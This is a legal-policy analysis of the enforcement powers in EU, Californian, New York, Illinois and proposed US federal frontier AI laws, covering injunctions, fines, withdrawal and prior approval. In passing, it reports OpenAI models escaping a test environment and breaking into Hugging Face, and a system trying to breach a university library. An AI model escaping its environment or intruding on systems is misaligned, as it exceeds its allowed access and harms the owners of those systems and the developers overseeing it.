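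The Commission can therefore request a missing copyright policy as soon as it notices the omission, but it can't use the same paragraph to request a missing safety test. It would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk. That evaluation may miss security failures, such as the provider keeping the model's weights on a poorly protected server. Wilson Sonsini summarizes the Commission's power as one to require "corrective or risk-mitigation measures", which is correct but omits this difference.

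The gap may not matter much in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 itself. A provider facing a fine would have a strong reason to run the missing test, and could offer to do so in a structured dialogue. The gap matters more when the provider denies the breach, because the Commission would then have to prove it or evaluate the model before it could insist on anything.

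Providers of models that came onto the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties, so a request to comply before then would be premature. But Article 93(1)(b) depends on risk, so the Commission could argue that it already applies to these models.

### The provider's rights

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the official checking of products on sale. Before acting, the Commission must give the provider at least ten working days to respond. It must also state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the provider how and by when to challenge it. In an urgent case involving safety or another public interest, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

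The duty to state grounds matters because Article 93, unlike Article 91, doesn't specify what a request must contain. A provider told only to "improve its safeguards" wouldn't know what would satisfy the Commission, and could complain that it had no fair chance to respond.

A provider could probably also ask the EU's courts to annul the request. Under the general rules for such cases, it would normally have to comply while the case was pending, unless the court suspended the request. If the provider refused, it would get another hearing before the Commission imposed a fine.

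### Why a "request" works as an order

A provider could argue that it may decline measures the Commission requests under Article 93. The article uses only the verb "request" for these measures, but describes commitments as "binding" and has the Commission adopt them "by decision".

Article 101 makes that argument hard to sustain, because failing to take a requested measure is itself a ground for a fine. For the company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. By contrast, a telephone carrier could safely ignore an FCC "forfeiture order" until the Justice Department had won a trial. If a provider ignores an Article 93 request, the Commission can impose a fine by its own decision, and the provider has to go to court to avoid paying. Judged by the consequences of refusal, the European "request" is closer to a binding order than the FCC's "forfeiture order" was.

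It still isn't quite the same as a court order. An American company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt, and a judge can keep raising the fines until it obeys, or even jail the people responsible. The Commission has no such power over a provider's managers. A very rich company could pay the fine and continue as before, though the Commission might then ask it to withdraw the model.

### What the state laws let a court order

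California's SB 53 gives the Attorney General no right to an injunction against an unsafe practice. Its enforcement section, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), provides only for a civil penalty. Whistleblowers can sue under the law's employee protections, but can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A court might order a company to stop punishing a researcher who reported a dangerous model, but that order wouldn't make the company fix the model.

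New York's amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, likewise lets the Attorney General sue only "to recover a civil penalty". The 2025 text also allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", and its deletion weakens any argument that a court should read an injunction into the amended act. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces the older version, including this power, which never came into force.

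New York's legislature has written such a power into the General Business Law, which also contains the RAISE Act. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1508*, as reproduced by Public.Law, lets the Attorney General sue anyone who "has engaged in or is about to engage in" a practice its article forbids. A court can order the company to stop the practice, give up its profits and destroy data it obtained unlawfully. The civil penalty is at most $5,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, but the Attorney General has far more control over what the company does next.

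Illinois follows the same pattern as New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, penalizes a large developer that fails to have an audit but gives no one the power to make the developer hire an auditor or adopt the auditor's recommendations. The state's emergency-management agency, like New York's office, can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that its disclosure statement is missing or contains false information. The daily fine pushes a company to correct that statement, which covers only basic company details.

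### Whether consumer law fills the gap

All three state laws leave other legal remedies in place, the most promising of which is general consumer-protection law. California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates SB 53, so the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply.

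The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled on it. The company would reply that the legislature chose a penalty of up to $1 million as the only remedy, but the text of SB 53 gives that reply limited support. It lets only the Attorney General recover the penalty, which prevents private plaintiffs from recovering it but doesn't address injunctions under other laws.

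New York's Attorney General can ask a court to stop deceptive practices and repeated or persistent illegality in business. A single skipped test might not count as repeated or persistent. Illinois also allows injunctions against deceptive and unfair practices. On March 27, 2026, the day she signed the RAISE amendment, Governor Hochul also signed a bill concerning the Attorney General's ability to protect New Yorkers from "unfair, deceptive and abusive business practices" (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8811*, 2026). The word "unfair" could be useful because a company that honestly describes a weak safeguard might still arguably treat people unfairly by selling the model.

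The larger problem is that an order might not require much. If the company's only offence is departing from its framework, the court can order it to follow the framework. The company could then weaken the framework, publish a justification and comply by doing less. An order to follow a framework that was weak from the start wouldn't help either.

An attorney general could try to avoid this by arguing that the weak safeguard was unfair, whatever the framework promised. The court would then have to decide how good a safeguard against biological misuse should be, and the frontier AI statute has no standard to guide it. The argument would be even harder to make about a model that a company used only internally, because consumer law developed mainly to deal with what companies sell and advertise. So an attorney general could probably use consumer law to make developers keep their promises and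 stop deceiving people, but it is an uncertain way to make an honest developer adopt a better safety plan.

### Injunctions under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have solved much of this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care and letting the Attorney General seek an injunction. Commentators disagreed about when the Attorney General could have sought one, because late amendments had narrowed the bill's enforcement section.

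According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the final, amended version of SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, read the amendments as a limit on fines, and thought a court could still have ordered a company to fix a violation, or to stop, before any harm.

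The enrolled text, the version that the California Legislature sent to the governor, supports Mowshowitz. It allows the Attorney General to sue "for a violation of this chapter" and lists seven kinds of remedy. Only the first, a penalty based on the cost of computing power, requires harm or imminent risk. "Injunctive or declaratory relief" is the fourth and has no such condition. The second and third, penalties for mistreating whistleblowers and for misconduct by auditors and computing-cluster operators, don't require harm either, which would make little sense if the condition applied to the whole section.

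Brookings also overstated how strict the condition for the main penalty was. The text required only bodily harm, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, which is far less than "critical harm". But Brookings was right that the amendments weakened the bill considerably. Mowshowitz called the loss of large fines before harm "a huge change" and found it "rather scary" in a law about potential catastrophes.

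He also thought that an injunction before harm would be "a high bar to clear". That depends on the violation. A company that had written no safety protocol, or hired no auditor, would have had very little defense. The state would have had a much harder time proving that a company's safeguards fell short of reasonable care. Under the bill, courts would have considered the protocol's quality, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Each side could have found experts to support it on at least some of these points.

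If the state had won, the court could have ordered the company to do more than it had promised. The bill required reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards", so a judge who found the biological-weapon test too easy could have required a better one. Under the three state laws, a judge could usually require no more than the company's own framework does, even if consumer law allows an injunction.

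SB 1047 would also have allowed declaratory relief, in which a court rules on what the law requires without ordering or punishing anything. A court could have used it to settle a question like the one in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a phrase in OpenAI's framework meant. Under SB 53, the attorney general can only sue for a penalty, and so has less reason to bring a close case.

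### Can penalties do the work of an order?

A penalty can change a company's conduct only if breaking the rule costs more than obeying it. Suppose the company with $20 billion in turnover has to delay a new model by a week to install a safeguard its framework requires, and the model would bring in a tenth of the company's annual revenue. The delay would cost about $38 million if the company never recovered the lost sales. California would have to prove 39 violations at the maximum penalty to make skipping the safeguard more expensive, and New York 14. A single maximum EU fine would be more than 15 times the cost of the delay.

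Supporters of lighter laws can reply that bad publicity adds to the penalties for breaking them. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost goodwill among AI users alongside SB 53's penalties as a risk of breaking the law. Mowshowitz made a similar argument for SB 1047, that once companies publish their plans, outsiders can point out failures, warn the company and put public pressure on it. One advantage of publicity over fines is that it can be used against a plan that is honest but weak. For example, a journalist can ridicule an easy test that no state official could penalize.

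But publicity works only on what outsiders can see. All three state laws keep the summaries of risks from internal use confidential, so nobody outside government could criticize a company for what they contain. Mowshowitz's sequence also ended with an injunction if the situation became dire enough, while SB 53 provides for publicity but not the injunction. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI responded to a public accusation by defending its own reading of the framework. One dispute doesn't prove much, but it shows how a company can withstand criticism when its promise is open to interpretation.

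Repeated fines are a better substitute in theory, and New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine after a first violation. But repeated fines require repeated violations, so a company fined for skipping a test could end the fines by dropping the test from its framework. That would not work if an official could order the test, as the Commission can after an evaluation raises serious concern.

Penalties may be most useful as a bargaining tool. A company that wants to end a lawsuit can agree to change its practices, and a judge can make the agreement a court order that the state can enforce. An attorney general can thus obtain corrective measures that the frontier AI statute doesn't provide. A $1 million penalty is weak leverage, but California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person deceived. That law could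 be the more serious threat to a company whose chatbot has millions of users.

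## Authority to stop a model's release

A corrective order usually leaves a model on sale while the company fixes it. If the fault is too dangerous for that, an official needs a way to keep the model off the market. Frontier AI laws and bills use four devices that are easy to confuse: prior approval, filing conditions, release bans and withdrawal powers. Release bans forbid the release of dangerous models but leave each developer to judge whether its own model is dangerous. Withdrawal powers let an official restrict or remove a particular model.

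### Prior approval

None of the enacted laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. In California, New York and Illinois, a company can lawfully release a model before any official has looked at it, because it can publish its transparency report at the moment of release. The amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, lets the new office collect reports, write rules and levy small fines, but not approve or refuse a model.

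In the EU, providers that sign the code of practice send model reports to the AI Office. The AI Act doesn't require them to wait for a reply before releasing a model. The Act's rules on high-risk AI require an assessment before sale, but they cover products with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants, not the general-purpose model underneath.

California's SB 1047 would not have required approval before release either. A developer could have sent its first signed compliance statement up to 30 days after release, so the Attorney General might not have read the company's assessment of the dangers until the model had been in use for a month.

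### The release ban in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of any covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The version the Legislature passed also banned any use of such a model that wasn't exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could not have let its own engineers write software with it. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban on release, but the amended act dropped it.

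The developer would have decided for itself whether the ban applied, by judging whether the risk that remained after it had assessed the model and added safeguards was unreasonable. The company whose biological-weapon test was too easy would probably have concluded that the risk was not unreasonable and released the model. The ban would have had no effect until the Attorney General found out, sued, and persuaded a judge that the company was wrong.

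The Attorney General would have known from the safety protocol, due before training, that a model was coming, but not what the tests later found. A lawsuit before release would have been possible if the company had already broken another duty, for example by training without a protocol. But the company would not have broken the release ban itself until it released the model or started using it internally.

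The ban also put the burden of proof on the state. If nobody could tell how dangerous a model was, the Attorney General would have struggled to show the risk was unreasonable, and the model would have stayed on sale.

The law firm Pillsbury (2024) wrote that a developer that violated the bill could have its model suspended until it showed full compliance. The bill's enforcement section contains no such penalty. A judge might have ordered something similar, but only after the state had sued.

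The bill's shutdown rule would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but no official could have ordered one directly. The rule would mainly have made a court order more useful, since a company that had already built in a way to shut down its model couldn't have told a judge that doing so was technically impossible.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it didn't cover copies that other people held. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the means to shut down big customers' computing resources, which might have reached a few of those copies. The developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, because a hospital or power company might depend on the model.

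### Withdrawal from the EU market

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers. A withdrawal would end its supply. In a recall, the provider would also try to reach the people who already have it.

The Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the sole condition that this is "necessary and appropriate", the standard in the article's opening words. It does not need an evaluation under Article 92. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a mitigation such as a better filter, but not before it can request the model's withdrawal from the market.

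Legislators may have wanted the Commission to be able to act in an emergency, when an evaluation would take too long. But a provider would argue that a withdrawal can't be "necessary" if a milder measure would do, and that the Commission can hardly know whether one would without testing the model. EU courts would take that argument seriously because they expect measures to be proportionate. So the Commission would probably evaluate the model first unless it had other strong evidence, such as a serious incident report or the provider's own test results.

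It is less clear whether the Commission can act before a release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a provider could argue that an unreleased model is outside the Commission's reach. The Commission could answer that its power to "restrict" a model's availability includes preventing the first sale. The provider's argument seems stronger. But many companies release a new model to a few business customers first, and a sale to them would probably put it on the market. The Commission could then request that the company not release the model more widely.

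The power to stop a release works best on a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can cut off every user at once. It works poorly on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because the provider can take down its download page but can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Vehicle recalls depend on knowing who owns the cars, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has copies.

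Article 93 also applies only to providers, which excludes people who run a downloaded copy at home and websites that merely host the file. A company that heavily modifies the model and sells the result may become a provider, but the Commission would have to pursue each such company separately. For open weights, intervention is most useful before publication, when the Commission's authority is most doubtful.

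### New York's filing condition

Under the RAISE Act's filing condition, in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without the required statement and payment. The penalties in subdivision 5 show that this is not a licensing rule, although its wording resembles one.

As Public.Law reproduces it, N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* lets the office charge the $1,000 daily penalty for a missing or false statement and "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The subdivision doesn't let the office suspend a company's filing, refuse a properly completed statement or order the company to stop. A company that files but doesn't pay its assessment owes only the assessment, because the daily penalty doesn't apply to late payment.

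The company with $20 billion in turnover could go a year without filing the statement and owe only about ten minutes' revenue. The Attorney General might argue that the statement is a document the company had to "transmit" under the act, which would expose it to the main penalty of up to $1 million. The state might also ask a court to stop persistent illegality under New York's general business laws, but the company could end that case by filing the statement.

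The statement also doesn't include a model's name, capabilities or test results. A developer files it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners, and can release any number of new models between filings. The office's remaining task is to publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office can use the filings to see which companies it supervises, find whom to call in an emergency and help collect its running costs. But the act has no equivalent of the FDA's clinical hold, which can stop a drug trial after the company has filed its papers.

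Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the criterion for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. A company usually knows in advance how much computing power a training run will take, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk, and it can fine the provider for the breach. This duty is not a licence either, since the provider doesn't have to wait for permission. It is more useful to a regulator, though, because the notice concerns a particular model and goes to a body that can ask questions about it, evaluate it and later request its withdrawal.

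### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

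Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted new rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to requiring prior approval. As introduced, it would bar a developer from deploying an advanced model unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would not have to pass the tests, so it could still release a model that got bad results. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their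 AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in summer 2026, would create an emergency power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers a model before release more clearly than the EU's does. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that didn't comply could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill provides for licensing the independent organizations that would assess developers, but not for licensing models.

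The word "imminent" could limit the power considerably. If tests showed that a model would give beginners serious help with a pathogen, but nobody had tried to use it that way, a company could argue that the risk, though grave, isn't imminent. The EU's standard of "necessary and appropriate" doesn't require the risk to be imminent.

A small group of senators, including the Republican leader, John Thune, discussed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that companies could challenge in federal court a decision to block a model, but that the exact division of power was still under discussion. It matters whether the government would have to win in court first, because that would determine whether the company has to hold back its model or the public has to live with the risk during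 the delay. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the draft would also override state AI laws.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress, only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on a Politico report, there would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. That clause follows the federal government's move to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think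 tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline's proposals include government authority to block models that fail independent safety testing and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Unlike an approval requirement, a fixed wait would end whether or not officials were satisfied, but it would give them time to object if they had the power to do so.

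Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have done. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead outlaw a class of systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Officials applying that ban would have to decide whether a system counts as superintelligence, but not whether its developer had managed the risks well.

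Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have instead proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would hold developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do. It would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators that commit or attempt hacking offences, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

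### Proposals in the states

On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. The recommendations go well beyond both SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The legislature would have to turn them into law.

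New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez and state Representative Linda Serrato announced a plan for a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Safety and Accountability Act on October 1. It would require large companies to submit a risk assessment to a new state office 30 days before they start training a frontier model. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* says the plan was a response to an OpenAI system that tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library in May, which the university learned about only four months later.

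The 30 days resemble the wait before a drug trial, but the announced plan mentions civil penalties and no equivalent of the FDA's clinical hold. Unless the final bill adds one, the office could receive an alarming assessment and have no authority to delay the training. A company would also write the assessment before the model existed, so it could describe its precautions much better than the model's abilities.

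The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | At what point | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Automatic bar on developers outside the testing programme | Before release | Not enacted; sponsors sought a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or release | In the House; Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues |
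| Senate draft | Federal government, with a role for the courts | Release | Talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | "Early, private draft", according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in July; its sponsor plans to push it in the new Congress |
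| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Automatic ban | Release, with a pause on advanced development | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| California recommendations | The state | In an emergency | No law yet |
| New Mexico plan | Nobody, as announced | Assessment due 30 days before training | Planned for the session that starts in January 2027 |

More legislation may follow. Three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline for an AI safety bill on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

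### Should officials approve models before release?

Supporters of prior approval can point to irreversible harms. Withdrawing a model doesn't help the victims of a pathogen already made with it. A regulator that acts only after release must also notice the danger before someone exploits it.

Prior approval would also require the company to make the case for a model, whereas under a release ban or a withdrawal power the government has to make the case against it. This matters when the evidence is unclear, as it was about GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities in cybersecurity, because the company has the test results, and the engineers and money to do more tests.

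A company also has a motive to judge its own model safe enough, because it stands to lose sales, and perhaps its lead, if it decides otherwise. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of other organizations wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment. They did not ask for a licence, but someone would have to decide whether a model meets a standard that applies before release.

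Opponents can argue that no one knows how to decide well whether a model should be released. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who supports mandatory audits, told AP that as models get more powerful, "it's harder to conduct oversight of them". A regulator that had to refuse every doubtful model might refuse nearly every model. More likely, it would lower its standards until approval meant little, and companies could then cite that approval to customers and courts as proof that their models were safe.

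A regulator could avoid part of this problem by certifying something narrower than general safety, for instance that a model with its safeguards on doesn't give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. Even that requires an agreed test, so standards would have to come before approvals. California's recommendations start with standards, which seems the right order.

Delay is the most concrete cost of a review. Suppose the company with $20 billion in turnover expects its new model to bring in a tenth of its annual revenue. A 180-day review, the time the FDA has for a new drug, would cost it almost $1 billion in sales if it never recovered them. That is about the level of property damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under the state laws. A review that could prevent only a disaster of that size would hardly ever be worth the delay. But a review that cut the chance of a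 $100 billion disaster by one percentage point would roughly cover its cost, before counting any deaths. Whether a review is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely very large disasters are, and experts disagree widely about that.

A law could reduce the delay by letting a release go ahead automatically if the regulator didn't object within, say, 30 days. The regulator could also start its work during the company's own testing. Amodei says Anthropic has voluntarily put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, so some delay is clearly bearable. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to wait.

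Models also change more often than drugs, whose composition is fixed. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and approval of one version gives little assurance about a heavily altered one. If every update needed approval, companies might delay safety fixes along with new features. The state laws already limit a similar burden by requiring a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified" model. An approval law could use the same threshold, though companies would have a much stronger incentive to argue that their changes fell below it.

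Opponents also worry about foreign competition. Amodei wants a slower pace but still rejects a pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Prior approval of sales is much milder than a pause, and it would apply equally to foreign companies selling in the United States. But it wouldn't slow those companies' research or stop Americans from downloading open weights that they published abroad.

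Officials could also misuse the power to refuse a release, either to punish a company the government dislikes or to protect established companies from a new rival. The government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows why a developer might want a judge involved. Hawley sees the opposite danger, that the companies will end up writing the rules. The deadlines, written findings and right to appeal in drug law help prevent misuse by officials and would be worth copying. They do less to limit the companies' influence, because an agency with few experts of its own will tend to rely on the companies it regulates.

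Hawley's alternative is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability spares officials from predicting which models are dangerous, and companies know their own products best. It works less well for the worst cases because a company can't pay more than it has, so liability gives it no added reason to prevent harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Murphy proposes threatening executives with prison, but that also fails if no one survives to prosecute them.

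Supporters of prior approval must also decide when to require it. An approval rule that applied only at release would not have covered the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. If approval were required at the start of training, when New Mexico's deadline would require assessments, officials would have very little to judge. Requiring approval before extensive internal use would probably be better, since the model exists by then and the company has had time to test it. The regulator would need access to unreleased models, which companies will resist because those are their most valuable secrets.

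For a model that stays on its developer's servers, early notice to officials and a power to stop the model quickly could achieve much of what prior approval would, with less delay. The EU has most of this arrangement but lacks clear authority to act before release. The case for prior approval is strongest for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release. In the United States, an approval requirement might also face its hardest legal challenge when applied to open weights, because courts there have treated some computer code as speech and are very sceptical of rules that require official permission to publish.

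## How amendments changed what each law can do

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws contained several powers that the enacted versions lack, including release bans and court orders to fix a model. A description based on an earlier draft can therefore put a bill in the wrong category. In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that California's SB 1047 would let a court order a developer to shut down or delete a model. A month later, amendments had removed both orders from the bill's list of remedies.

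### SB 1047 before August 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, began with a bill that would have given the state a much larger role. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. Before training a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model had, or came close to having, a capability that would make it significantly easier to cause a disaster, such as one involving a mass-casualty weapon.

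A developer that could exclude this had to certify it under penalty of perjury and send the Division its reasons. A developer that could not exclude it could train the model only with safeguards, including the means to shut the model down. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite the safeguards, the developer could not begin training.

The Division would have reviewed the certifications and advised the Attorney General, but the committee's summary gives it no power to reject a certification or halt a training run, so the bill did not create a licence. The Division's main power was its guidance, because developers that couldn't make the safety determination would have had to implement all of it.

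According to Brookings, the most extreme critics claimed that the Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for doing AI research. The only basis for that claim was the perjury clause, since a false oath is a crime, but convicting anyone would have required a prosecutor and a court.

In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments that removed the safety determination and put the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. From 2028, the amendments would also have required developers to get a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before using a model commercially or releasing it.

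A developer would have needed consent before release from someone the state had authorized to give it. This was probably the closest that either of Wiener's bills came to prior approval. The committee insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI", which was literally true because no official would have approved a model. The final bill kept audits but made them annual and required no certificate before release.

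### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed changes. It objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company for large penalties over inadequate safety measures before any harm occurred.

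Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which measures work. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, and applying it to a product launch for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that a new agency with no experience building models could easily require the wrong things. It wanted the state to make companies publish a safety plan but leave the contents to them. The state would act before a disaster only if a company had no plan, failed to implement it, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a company would share liability if its weak plan had contributed to the harm.

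Like any liability rule, this would do little to deter a disaster larger than the company could pay for.

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, moved its three most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, and removed the penalty of perjury. They limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" against it.

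Other amendments strengthened the bill. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, instead of only sending them to the Division as in earlier versions. The state would write binding rules for auditors, and the Attorney General could seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented a material fact.

The amendments also seem to have switched which remedies depended on harm. In the March version, according to the Judiciary Committee, a court could order a remedy such as deleting a model only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but the committee mentioned no such condition for fines. In the final text, the main fine required harm or an imminent risk, and the injunction did not.

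In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the Attorney General could still enforce the entire bill through injunctions before any harm had occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". Calvin, a sponsor's lawyer, thought that courts would grant an injunction only against conduct that threatened irreparable injury, a standard he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". Both therefore understood that the state could go to court before a disaster, contrary to Brookings's narrower reading.

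The state lost more of its influence over safety standards. The March version required developers without a safety determination to implement the state's guidance. By July, according to Anthropic's first letter, developers only had to "consider" it, and Anthropic described the guidance in the August version as non-binding. Courts would then have decided, case by case, what counted as adequate safety. Brookings concluded that the change to "reasonable care" probably made the requirement less rigorous but more legally certain, since courts have applied that standard for centuries.

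Wiener told TechCrunch he believed he had addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and others in the industry (Zeff (2024), *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic was more guarded, judging the bill to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but wasn't certain. Democrats on the House Science Committee acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). The state Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), but the concessions did not persuade the governor.

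### The veto

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to which models SB 1047 covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

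He wrote that consequences for "bad actors" must be "clear and enforceable", and he rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe or leave the subject to the federal government. He did not say that the state would have too much power over developers, and he did not mention injunctions, audits or the release ban.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do little to explain SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties, so it relies on size even more heavily. In 2025, three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), used Newsom's argument against SB 53, pointing out that small firms can build risky models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. SB 53 also dropped the release ban and the injunction, which his veto message hadn't criticized.

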